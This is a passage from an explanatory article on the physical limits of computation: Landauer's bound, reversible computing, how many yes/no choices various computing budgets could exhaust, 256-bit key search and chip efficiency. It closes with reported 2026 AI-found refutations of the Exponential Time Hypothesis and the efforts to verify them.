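where V is the volume and r depends on how many kinds of particle are present. For light alone, r is 2 and the memory comes to 2.13 × 10^31 bits, which is about 75 billion times less than Bekenstein's bound allows. Nobody knows every kind of particle that would appear at such energies, but this matters little because of the fourth root. Even if r were 10,000 times larger, the memory would grow only tenfold. Doubling the volume adds just 19 per cent.

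### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these results in an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on 2 × 10^31 bits, so each bit can change about 10^19 times a second. Ordinary computers are far slower because almost all of their energy stays in the mass of their particles and they use huge numbers of electrons to store each bit.

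| One-kilogram computer | Memory (bits) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus | About 10^25 | About 10^40 |
| All mass turned into energy, in one litre | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^50 |
| Compressed into a black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 |

The second machine's memory would be at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would also have to get rid of its errors, and if the resulting heat leaves through the surface as radiation, the error rate must stay below one in every 10^10 operations. Even then, the machine would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the entire output of the Sun. Lloyd took this as a sign that real machines will have to run well below the limit.

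The black hole is even more speculative. It would evaporate after about 10^(-19) seconds, having performed at most 10^32 operations. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to tell whether anyone could read an answer from its radiation.

The first row of the table is a better guide to what engineers might one day approach, since physicists already store single bits on single atoms. It also doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption about the Margolus-Levitin theorem, because Lloyd based it on the strength of the forces between nuclei and electrons. But it is an estimate rather than a proven maximum.

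### The heat from erasing a bit

Heat is the most familiar of these limits, because every computer already needs cooling. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued that certain operations must give off a minimum amount of heat. The simplest is erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it was before:

1. Before the erasure, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in both cases, so two possible states of the memory have become one.
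2. The basic laws of physics never merge two states of an isolated system into one. If they did, nobody could work out the past from the present, even in principle.
3. The difference between the two cases must therefore survive somewhere else, such as in the motion of molecules around the memory. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2.
4. At absolute temperature T, such an increase in entropy requires kT ln 2 of heat.

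The Landauer bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 2.9 × 10^(-21) joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature. In 2012, ordinary computers used about a billion times as much energy for each operation.

The minimum heat from erasing one bit is tiny, but it adds up in a large search. A machine at room temperature that lists every plan with 100 yes/no choices, erasing just one bit per plan, must give off at least 3.6 × 10^9 joules, or about 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With 110 choices, the minimum is about a million kilowatt-hours. Refrigerating the machine doesn't help, because a refrigerator uses at least as much extra energy as the lower temperature saves. In deep space, where the surroundings are at about 3 K, the minimum would be about 100 times lower.

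In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound in a laboratory. They used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in a trap with two resting places, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they pushed the bead into the same place wherever it had started. The slower they did this, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2.

Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely in 2014. As a control, they moved the particle in a similar way without reducing the number of possible states, and found that this required no minimum energy. In 2016 another group erased bits in tiny magnets, the kind of component that a real memory might use, with 4.2 × 10^(-21) joules per bit, 44 per cent above the bound. An experiment in 2018 reached the bound with magnetic molecules at 1 K.

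Strictly speaking, the bound applies only to infinitely slow erasure. In 2020 Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed that erasing a bit within a limited time takes extra energy, and halving the time doubles the extra energy. Some philosophers of physics, including John Earman and John Norton, object that the usual arguments for the bound are circular because they assume the second law of thermodynamics, which the bound is often supposed to defend. Most physicists accept the bound, and the experiments agree with it.

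### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s John von Neumann supposed that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that the quick early answers about the limits of computing had all been misleading, and that the unavoidable heat comes from discarding information. Landauer (1996) argued in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication* that sending information doesn't require a minimum release of heat either, though the paper's methods are meant to establish a principle and are not practical designs.

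Ordinary logic gates such as AND discard information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The Toffoli gate has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only when the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, so it discards nothing. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the other two. Toffoli gates with some inputs fixed can be combined to perform every logical operation.

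The difficulty is that the machine fills up with leftovers, and throwing them away would cost exactly the heat that the gates have saved. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, solved this problem with a procedure in three stages:

1. Run the program, and record on a spare tape whatever is needed to undo each step.
2. Copy the answer onto blank memory. This erases nothing.
3. Run the program backwards, using the record to undo every step.

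At the end, the machine holds the input and the answer, and the spare tape is blank again. The machine can clear the tape this way because the record on it follows from the input and the program. It could not clear random data this way.

Bennett's procedure takes about twice as long as the original program and needs memory for every step, so a program that runs for a trillion steps needs a trillion entries on the tape. In 1989 Bennett found a way to use much less memory by doing more work. The method divides the program into stages and saves the machine's state at the end of a stage. To get from the start to the end of stage 2, the machine runs stage 1, runs stage 2, and then runs stage 1 backwards to clear its saved state. Advancing two stages therefore takes three runs. Treating each pair of stages as a single larger stage and repeating the process gives nine runs for four stages, 27 for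 eight, and so on. For about a million stages, the machine needs to hold only about 20 saved states at a time, but it does some 3,300 times as much work as the original program. Dividing the program differently reduces the extra work but uses more memory.

Exhaustive search is well suited to reversible computing. A machine can check one candidate, add the result (0 or 1) to a running total of solutions, undo the check and move on to the next candidate. It never has to erase anything, and the record it keeps for undoing its steps never needs to cover more than one check. Landauer's bound therefore does not limit the number of candidates a machine could check. The search still takes at least as many rounds as there are candidates, so reversible computing would reduce the energy it uses without making it faster.

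In practice, a reversible machine also loses energy through friction or electrical resistance. Engineers can reduce these losses by running each step more slowly, but they then need more processors to do the same work per second. Correcting errors also produces heat, because it erases the information about what went wrong. A machine that makes e errors per second must therefore give off at least e × kT ln 2 joules per second.

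Reversible hardware is at an early stage. Lloyd mentioned circuits that gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones, but they were still laboratory devices. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing was working on prototype chips that recover part of the energy in their circuits for reuse. The large AI data centres of 2026 run on conventional chips, which constantly erase bits, so the heat bound applies to them in full. However, the bound accounts for almost none of the energy they actually use.

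### Messages across a large machine

A larger machine can do more computing, but signals take longer to cross it. Suppose a calculation has a billion steps, and each step needs a result that the previous step produced on the far side of the machine. The table gives the least time the calculation could take if signals travel at the speed of light and everything else is instantaneous.

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross | Time for a billion steps |
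|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.3 billionths of a second | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 millionths of a second | 56 minutes |
| The Earth | 0.04 seconds | 16 months |
| The Earth's orbit around the Sun | 17 minutes | 32,000 years |

A sensible designer would run such a calculation in one small part of the machine if all the data fit there. The larger machine would then run it at the same speed as a small one. If the data don't fit, the delay grows with the size of the memory. Jordan notes that the average distance between two parts grows with the cube root of their number, so a typical message takes ten times as long in a memory 1,000 times larger.

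The same problem affects even the ultimate laptop. Each of its bits could change around 10 billion times while a signal crosses its 10 centimetres. Lloyd describes it as a highly parallel machine, because its parts have to do most of their computing without receiving signals from one another. Shrinking the machine shortens the delay, but signals arrive as quickly as the bits change only when the machine is as dense as a black hole.

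Bremermann's conjecture also implies a limit for very small machines, which Woody Bledsoe, an early AI researcher, worked out in 1960. A machine that fetches data quickly must be small, because signals have to travel across it. But a small machine made of ordinary matter has little mass, so under the conjecture it can handle few bits in the time available. Even a two-bit machine could not fetch its bits in less than about 10^(-20) seconds, unless it was denser than any material on Earth. If the conjecture is right, a machine of ordinary matter that performs one step at a time can't exceed about 10^20 steps per second.

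These delays do little to slow a search that just lists candidates, because each part of the machine can check its own share of the search space and send a message only if it finds a solution. They slow a search more when each result determines where to look next, as when a mathematician tries a proof, sees why it fails and changes the approach. A machine the size of a planet could pursue an enormous number of such lines of reasoning at once, but it couldn't pursue any single line faster than a small machine with the same parts.

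### Computing in the far future

A finite machine might still perform an unlimited number of operations if it could run forever. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this in 1979. The universe cools as it expands, and the Landauer bound falls with the temperature, so a patient civilisation could make a fixed store of energy last forever:

1. Use half of the energy for thinking, and then hibernate until the temperature of the surroundings has halved.
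2. Use half of the remaining energy. This is only half as much as before, but erasing a bit now costs half as much, so it pays for the same number of thoughts.
3. Repeat this without end.

The energy used is half of the original store, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the original store. The number of thoughts grows without limit, though the pauses between them keep getting longer.

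Dyson assumed that the temperature would keep falling towards absolute zero. In the late 1990s, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and in 2000 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman explained why this ruins the plan. In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, there is a distance beyond which light can never reach an observer. This horizon gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, with the temperature

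T = ħc/(2πkR),

where R is the distance to the horizon. For the acceleration that astronomers measure, T is about 2 × 10^(-30) K, and the surroundings never get colder than that. Erasing a bit will then always cost at least about 2 × 10^(-53) joules. One joule would pay for some 5 × 10^52 erasures, which is an enormous number but a finite one. The supply of energy is finite too, because the expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. If the acceleration ever stopped, the argument would no longer apply.

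In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković calculated that a civilisation could perform about 10^30 times as many erasures with the same energy if it waited more than a trillion years for the universe to cool. Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a computer could transfer its waste entropy to matter that is far from maximum entropy, rather than to the radiation that fills space. The present universe contains plenty of such matter, which could absorb one bit for each bit erased just as well today as in the distant future.

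Reversible computing needs no energy for each step, but finite memory still limits it. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states. If it follows fixed rules and runs for long enough, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. It would need more and more memory to keep producing new results, but an accelerating universe leaves only a finite amount of matter within reach.

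## How many possibilities a physical machine could check

The physical bounds are easier to compare when each is converted into a number of operations and then into a number of yes/no choices. If checking a candidate takes one operation, a machine that can perform 2^n operations can check every combination of n choices. The last column of the table rounds n down to a whole number.

| Computing budget | Operations | Yes/no choices it could exhaust |
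|---|---|---|
| Largest known AI training run | 5 × 10^26 | 88 |
| One gigawatt for a year, with Nvidia H100 chips | 4.5 × 10^28 | 95 |
| One gigawatt for a year, at the estimated limit of silicon chips | 9 × 10^30 | 102 |
| One gigawatt for a year, at the Landauer bound and room temperature | 1.1 × 10^37 | 123 |
| The Sun's whole output for a year, on the same terms | 4.2 × 10^54 | 181 |
| A computer the size of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the age of the Earth | 10^93 | 308 |
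| All the matter in the observable universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 398 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated the first figure for the model Grok 4. Companies seldom publish such numbers, so newer runs may well be larger. The budget lies between 2^88 (3.1 × 10^26) and 2^89.

A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, supplies 3.2 × 10^16 joules in a year. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^(-21) joules, so this energy is enough for at most 1.1 × 10^37 erasures, slightly more than 2^123. The Sun gives off 1.2 × 10^34 joules in a year, enough for at most 4.2 × 10^54 erasures. If a machine erases one bit per candidate, these are also the maximum numbers of candidates it could check, but a reversible machine could avoid the erasures.

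For the Earth-sized computer, Bremermann multiplied 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram by 6 × 10^27 grams and by the age of the Earth, which he put at up to 10^10 years. This gives 4 × 10^92 bits, or roughly 10^93. The total falls to about 10^92 with the modern age of 4.5 billion years and the unrounded speed limit, which means the machine could handle only three fewer binary choices.

Bremermann gave a search over 300 yes/no variables as an example of a hopeless one, but by his figures the Earth-sized computer could check all 2 × 10^90 candidates in about 54 million years, at one bit per candidate. The search is still hopeless for any machine much lighter than the Moon, which would need longer than the age of the Earth.

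The last row comes from Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take a cube whose sides are as long as the distance light travels in 10^10 years, roughly the age of the universe. Its volume is about 10^78 cubic metres.
2. At an average density of 10^(-27) kilograms per cubic metre, the cube contains about 10^51 kilograms of matter, or 8 × 10^67 joules of energy.
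3. Dividing the energy by ħ gives the number of operations per second allowed by the Margolus-Levitin theorem, apart from a small factor. The result is 7 × 10^101.
4. Multiplying by the age of the universe in seconds, 3 × 10^17, gives 2 × 10^119 operations.

Lloyd rounds this to 10^120. Including the small factors that the calculation ignores would give 10^123, enough for ten more choices. The estimate relies on the Margolus-Levitin theorem, so Jordan's objection applies to it. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate of what all the world's computers had done in the two years up to 2002 is 10^31 elementary operations, enough for 102 choices.

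The rows count different things. An operation in a training run is a multiplication or addition of two numbers, which takes thousands of transistors, while the Landauer rows count erased bits and the Bremermann row counts transmitted bits. Checking a real candidate also takes more than one operation. These differences have little effect on the last column, because a check that takes a thousand operations lowers each entry by only ten.

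Bremermann called a problem *transcomputational* if it requires processing more than 10^93 bits. Examples include testing every combination of settings for a circuit's 309 on/off inputs and going through every black-and-white pattern on an 18-by-18 grid. The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* notes that the label applies to a method rather than a problem, because a better algorithm may avoid most of the work. Its example is the first program written by Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, which was meant to move a knight to every square of a chessboard exactly once. Before running it, Wozniak realised that trying every move would take about 10^25 years. With a good rule for choosing the next move, a computer can find such a route in a fraction of a second.

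### What a larger budget buys

The budget grows by a factor of 2 × 10^93 from the top row of the table to the bottom, but the number of choices grows only from 88 to 398. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds about 3.3 choices, because 2^3.3 is about 10.

A larger computing budget helps much more if the number of steps grows as n^3. Having ten times as many operations more than doubles the size of the largest solvable problem, since the cube root of 10 is about 2.15. The next table shows the effect of a millionfold increase, starting from the budget of the largest known training run. It includes an intermediate case, 1.1^n, in which the work grows exponentially but by only 10 per cent for each extra choice.

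| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest n with 5 × 10^26 steps | Largest n with a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 88 | 108 |
| 1.1^n | 645 | 789 |
| n^3 | 790 million | 79 billion |

According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ten more years of growth at that rate would let an exhaustive search cover 23 more yes-or-no choices, while a method that takes n^3 steps on a problem of size n could handle problems over 200 times larger.

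A better method can also achieve what no increase in hardware could. Replacing a 2^n method with a 1.1^n method could raise the number of choices the same machine can handle from 88 to 645. Handling 645 choices with the old method would take more than 10^167 times as much computing power, far more than the last row of the first table allows. Whether a method that much faster exists depends on the problem.

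### Searching for a 256-bit key

Cryptographic keys are a good test of these budgets, because designers want exhaustive search to be the best available attack. AES-256, a widely used encryption method, has a secret key of 256 binary digits, so there are about 1.2 × 10^77 possible keys. An attacker who tries them in random order will need to try half of them on average. That number of tries is far beyond the Sun's budget in the first table but well within the Earth-sized computer's.

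The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in a 1996 textbook that nobody will ever search through so many keys. Schneier (2009), in *The Doghouse*, repeats the argument:

1. At 3.2 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, changing one bit takes at least 4.4 × 10^(-23) joules.
2. A year of the Sun's output would therefore pay for 2.7 × 10^56 changes, enough to run a 187-digit binary counter through all its values.
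3. The energy of a typical supernova, leaving out its neutrinos, could do the same for a counter with 219 digits.
4. Neither comes close to 256 digits, and the counter has not even tested any keys.

Schneier concluded that such attacks will be infeasible until computers are "built from something other than matter". By the same arithmetic, counting to 2^256 would take 5 × 10^54 joules. That much energy does exist, since it is roughly what all the stars in the Milky Way give off in ten billion years.

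The argument also assumes that changing a bit always uses up energy. Goldberg (2001), in *septillion operations per second*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, objected that reversible computing can go below this limit. Without the energy limit, only the limit on speed remains, and it allows far more operations. At Bremermann's limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, at one operation per key. Adam Goucher wrote on the same mailing list that Bremermann's limit rules out trying every 512-bit key, but not every 256-bit key.

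The two calculations differ so much because the fast search would have to be almost perfectly reversible. If the machine erased just one bit per key at room temperature, it would need as much energy as 600 trillion Earths would release if all their mass turned into energy. No known law strictly forbids the search, but nobody knows how to build the machine.

One gigawatt of H100 chips would take about 7.5 billion years to perform even one operation for each 128-bit key. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's. According to Schneier, AES with a 256-bit key is only about 40 per cent slower than with a 128-bit key, although it has 3 × 10^38 times as many keys. He doesn't expect even a quantum computer to search them all. Real attackers look for a shortcut in the cipher, and a limit on exhaustive search doesn't protect against that.

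### How far present chips are from the bounds

The H100, a chip for AI data centres that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts. This comes to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Each operation therefore takes as much energy as erasing about 250 million bits at the Landauer bound.

Much of the energy goes into moving data. The next table uses typical figures collected by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips.)

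| Task on a modern chip | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^(-16) to 10^(-13) | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10^(-13) | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 6 × 10^(-13) | 200 million |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^(-12) | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a single bit from memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic on a whole 16-bit number.

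Ho and colleagues estimated how much better silicon chips could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V^2.

Here N is both the number of transistors that switch and the number of wires the chip charges, Q is the energy per switch, C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre stores per volt), L is the wire's length, and V is the voltage.

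Each of these quantities has a lower limit. Random heat would keep flipping a transistor that worked at the Landauer bound, so reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy. Even a very simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has to switch about 30 transistors. Halving the voltage cuts the energy used in the wires to a quarter. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts. At that minimum, however, a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, which makes errors very hard to avoid. Ho and colleagues therefore took 0.1 volts as the lowest realistic value.

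They then drew values at random from a plausible range for each quantity. The central estimate was 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. A typical error is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The estimate covers only conventional chips, so other designs, such as reversible circuits, might do better.

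In the first table, the 200-fold improvement adds only seven choices. The remaining gap between the best silicon chips and the Landauer bound is about a millionfold, or 21 choices, mainly because an operation involves many switches and long wires. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. If that continued, chips would reach the estimated limit about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s.

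The gap in speed is far wider. Even if each of the H100's operations counts as 5,000 elementary ones, the chip performs about 5 × 10^18 elementary operations per second. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 per second, about 2 × 10^21 times as many.

### Power, cooling and construction

Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that hardware may fall behind software well before any fundamental limit on computation matters, because data centres need power, cooling and networks that take time to build. The largest known AI data centre draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all of its electricity ends up as heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

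Burtsev illustrates the effect with a model in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power grows by a factor of about 19 in 12 years. Without hardware limits, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 12 years. If the world has eight times as much computing power as AGI needs when AGI arrives, it will have about 150 times as much as AGI needs 12 years later, so hardware causes no delay. If it starts with only twice as much as AGI needs, it will have about 38 times as much after 12 years, which is less than the required 100, so the step takes longer.

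These numbers are assumptions, and the growth rate looks low by present standards. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about five years. Companies also plan to keep building quickly. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

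The price of electricity will matter more as chips get cheaper. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took only about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But even if chips were free and reached the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, a dollar of electricity would power about 10^22 operations. At one operation per candidate, the electricity to check every combination of 100 choices would cost about $120 million. It would cost about $125 billion for 110 choices and about $127 trillion for 120, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

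Growth in power must also slow down eventually. The record for the power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If this continued for another 22 years, one data centre would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, which Goucher puts at 89 petawatts. With chips of the same efficiency, it could check every combination of only about 26 more yes-or-no choices than the largest data centre can today.

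## How secure the assumptions about hardness are

Nobody has proved that 3-SAT, or any other NP-complete problem, takes exponential time, or even that P and NP are different. The view that hard search problems limit every intelligence therefore depends on conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted one of the most widely used conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

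If P and NP differ, then no polynomial-time method solves every 3-SAT formula, but slower methods could still exist that take less than exponential time. For example, a method that took n^(log2 n) steps for n variables would eventually be slower than any polynomial-time method, but for 300 variables it would need only about 2.4 × 10^20 steps, which a single H100 chip could perform in about three days. Showing that 3-SAT takes exponential time requires a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

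### Conjectures stronger than P ≠ NP

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the claim that, for some constant c above zero, no method can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview with complexity theorists, overstates the ETH as the claim that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Researchers already had a 3-SAT method that takes about 1.307^n steps, or 8 × 10^34 for 300 variables, compared with 2 × 10^90 for exhaustive search. Because c can be tiny, even a method that took 1.000001^n steps would not have refuted the ETH.

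The strong ETH is the hypothesis that exhaustive search becomes almost unbeatable as k grows, for formulas whose conditions can mention up to k variables. For example, if k is large enough, no method would solve every such formula in 2^(0.99n) steps. The encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis* explains that, if the hypothesis is true, no method is much faster than exhaustive search when the conditions can have any length.

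Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a more cautious conjecture in 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). According to SH, no method can solve satisfiability in only 2^(L^c) steps, where L is the length of the whole formula and c is any fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. SH allows a method that takes 2^(L/log L) steps, because L/log L eventually exceeds L^c for every such c.

In the table, each conjecture implies the ones below it.

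| Conjecture | What it claims | Status if the October algorithms are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ETH | With long enough conditions, nothing clearly beats 2^n steps | False |
| ETH | 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero | False |
| SH | Satisfiability needs more than 2^(L^(1−e)) steps for every e above zero | Open |
| P ≠ NP | 3-SAT needs more than polynomial time | Open |

### How the ETH made other problems look hard

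Researchers used the ETH to estimate how hard hundreds of other problems are. The delivery tour on a flat map is a good example. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, list a known translation that turns a formula with s variables and conditions in total into a map with roughly s^2 cities. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that someone had a method for finding the shortest tour of N cities in 2^(N^0.49) steps.
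2. Take any 3-SAT formula with n variables. It might have far more conditions than variables, which would make the map too large for the argument to work. A result called the sparsification lemma avoids this by splitting the formula into several formulas, each with a number of conditions roughly proportional to n. The original has a solution exactly when at least one of these does.
3. Translate each of these formulas into a map. Since N is about s^2, the tour method takes about 2^(s^0.98) steps on each map.
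4. As s grows, s^0.98 becomes an ever smaller fraction of s, and s is proportional to n. The whole procedure would therefore beat 2^(cn) steps for every c above zero, which contradicts the ETH.

If the ETH is true, the exponent for delivery tours must grow at least as fast as the square root of N. A known algorithm achieves this rate, so researchers thought they knew almost exactly how hard the problem was. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers rely on the ETH.

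### Two announcements on one day

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and Anthropic published its own refutation of the hypothesis a few hours later. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model found the proof on 16 October and software checked it the next day. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic's paper lists "Claude (Anthropic)" as its author and that, according to Anthropic, a research model found the core algorithm without human input, also on 16 October.

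Both algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula exactly, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has one. Both papers give the running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O stands for an unstated constant factor. The ratio log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below every fixed fraction of n, which refutes the ETH. With natural logarithms, the ratio is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100 variables. The same bound, with a different constant, holds for conditions of any fixed length, so it also refutes the strong ETH.

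The algorithms are still far from polynomial time, so they don't settle whether P equals NP or contradict Aaronson's NP Hardness Assumption, which is also about polynomial time.

### How to count solutions without trying them all

Counting a formula's solutions is much easier when the formula splits into independent parts. Suppose that 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 and no condition mentioned variables from both. A computer could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two numbers, trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. In hard formulas, however, any division of the variables into large groups leaves many conditions that mention variables from more than one group.

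One of OpenAI's methods alters the formula until it does split. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate it with three variables and two conditions, "a or b is true" and "b or c is true". Five of the eight assignments meet both conditions. The method finds this number as follows:

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Give each condition a score of 1 if an assignment meets it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores and adding up the products for all eight assignments gives the number of solutions.
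2. In the second condition, replace b with the mixture (1 − T) × b + T × c, where T works like a dial. With a suitable formula for the scores, the total becomes 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1, the second condition mentions only c, so the formula splits. The part with a and b has three solutions and the part with c has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The totals for different values of T lie on a straight line, and its slope at T = 1 is −2. Going back to T = 0 therefore adds 2, which gives the correct answer of 5.

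With more variables, the line becomes a curve, and to reconstruct it the method needs information from several settings of the dial, including rates of change at each one. These rates take a lot of computation because the formula splits at the exact setting but not at nearby ones.

Anthropic's algorithm works with tables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes its central problem as a network in which every pair of nodes has a connection. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

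1. Divide the conditions into K groups. Connect every pair of groups with a string of bits, which carries the values on which the groups have to agree.
2. Give each group a table. For every setting of the group's own strings, the table shows how many ways there are to meet its conditions.
3. For each setting of all the strings, multiply the matching entries from the K tables. The sum of these products is the number of solutions.
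4. To avoid going through every setting, merge the tables. Merging two groups removes the string between them, but the new table needs an entry for every setting of all the strings that lead to other groups.

The large merged tables are the obstacle. If the strings carry S bits in total, checking every setting takes about 2^S steps. When there are many groups, merging the tables in a fixed order reduces this to about 2^(4S/9) steps at best, which is still exponential in S.

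The new algorithm gets around this by giving each end of a string its own copy of the bits and adding a test that the copies agree. If the two copies of a single bit are x and y, each either +1 or −1, then (1 + xy)/2 equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. In each of its two terms, the part that depends on x is separate from the part that depends on y, so a computer can work on the two ends independently.

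For one bit, this saves nothing, because two terms have replaced two possible values. Anthropic's algorithm saves work by rewriting many tests together as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. Each term has its own order of merging that takes little computation, and the total is still exact. The merged groups form a smaller network of the same kind, so the algorithm can repeat the rewriting.

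### What the proof checks establish

Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Lean is good at catching gaps that a reader might miss in a long proof, and OpenAI's proof is about sixty pages long. If the Lean software works correctly, the final statement follows from the initial definitions and axioms.

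People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, if the definition of running time counted an operation on two numbers with a billion digits each as a single step, Lean could verify the theorem, but it wouldn't show how long a real computer would take. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, expects OpenAI's proof to survive review, but told reporters that people must compare the formal statement with the paper's claim. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but the bound is still enough to refute the ETH.

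Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the ETH for years. They said that taking part was not a certification, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. Some academics criticised OpenAI for choosing the reviewers itself. According to the news report *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), the experts had not yet judged the proofs as of 7 November.

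Researchers differ in how confidently they describe the result. Brunner and colleagues state that the ETH is false, and Majdoddin calls it refuted. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, says the algorithms refute the ETH if the reported bounds hold. Dias and Lima call it a claimed refutation and assume OpenAI's proofs are correct without assessing them. Scott Aaronson and an ETH research group at the University of California, San Diego, are among those who have proposed a weaker replacement for the ETH, though proposing one does not certify the proofs.

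*An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a shorter proof in late November. They describe the 18-page proof as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore possible constructions and help with the writing, but say the main ideas are their own. With two machine-checked proofs and a third that a specialist could read in a few days, the ETH is very probably false, even without a verdict from the review.

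### Inputs too large for the universe

A better growth rate alone does not determine the input size at which a new algorithm starts to beat the best older one. This crossover size also depends heavily on the constants that O notation hides. Dias and Lima calculated that the general bound would fall below the 2^n steps of exhaustive search at about 10^32 variables if the hidden constant were 2, about 10^126 if it were 3, and about 10^3517 if it were 10.

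Majdoddin extracted the actual constants for Anthropic's algorithm and found several improvements. The next table compares the algorithms with the best older methods.

| Algorithm | Type of formula | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | One condition per variable | 2^33,858 conditions |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | One condition per variable | 2^420 conditions |
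| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
| OpenAI's | One condition per variable | 2^(4.4 × 10^10) conditions |

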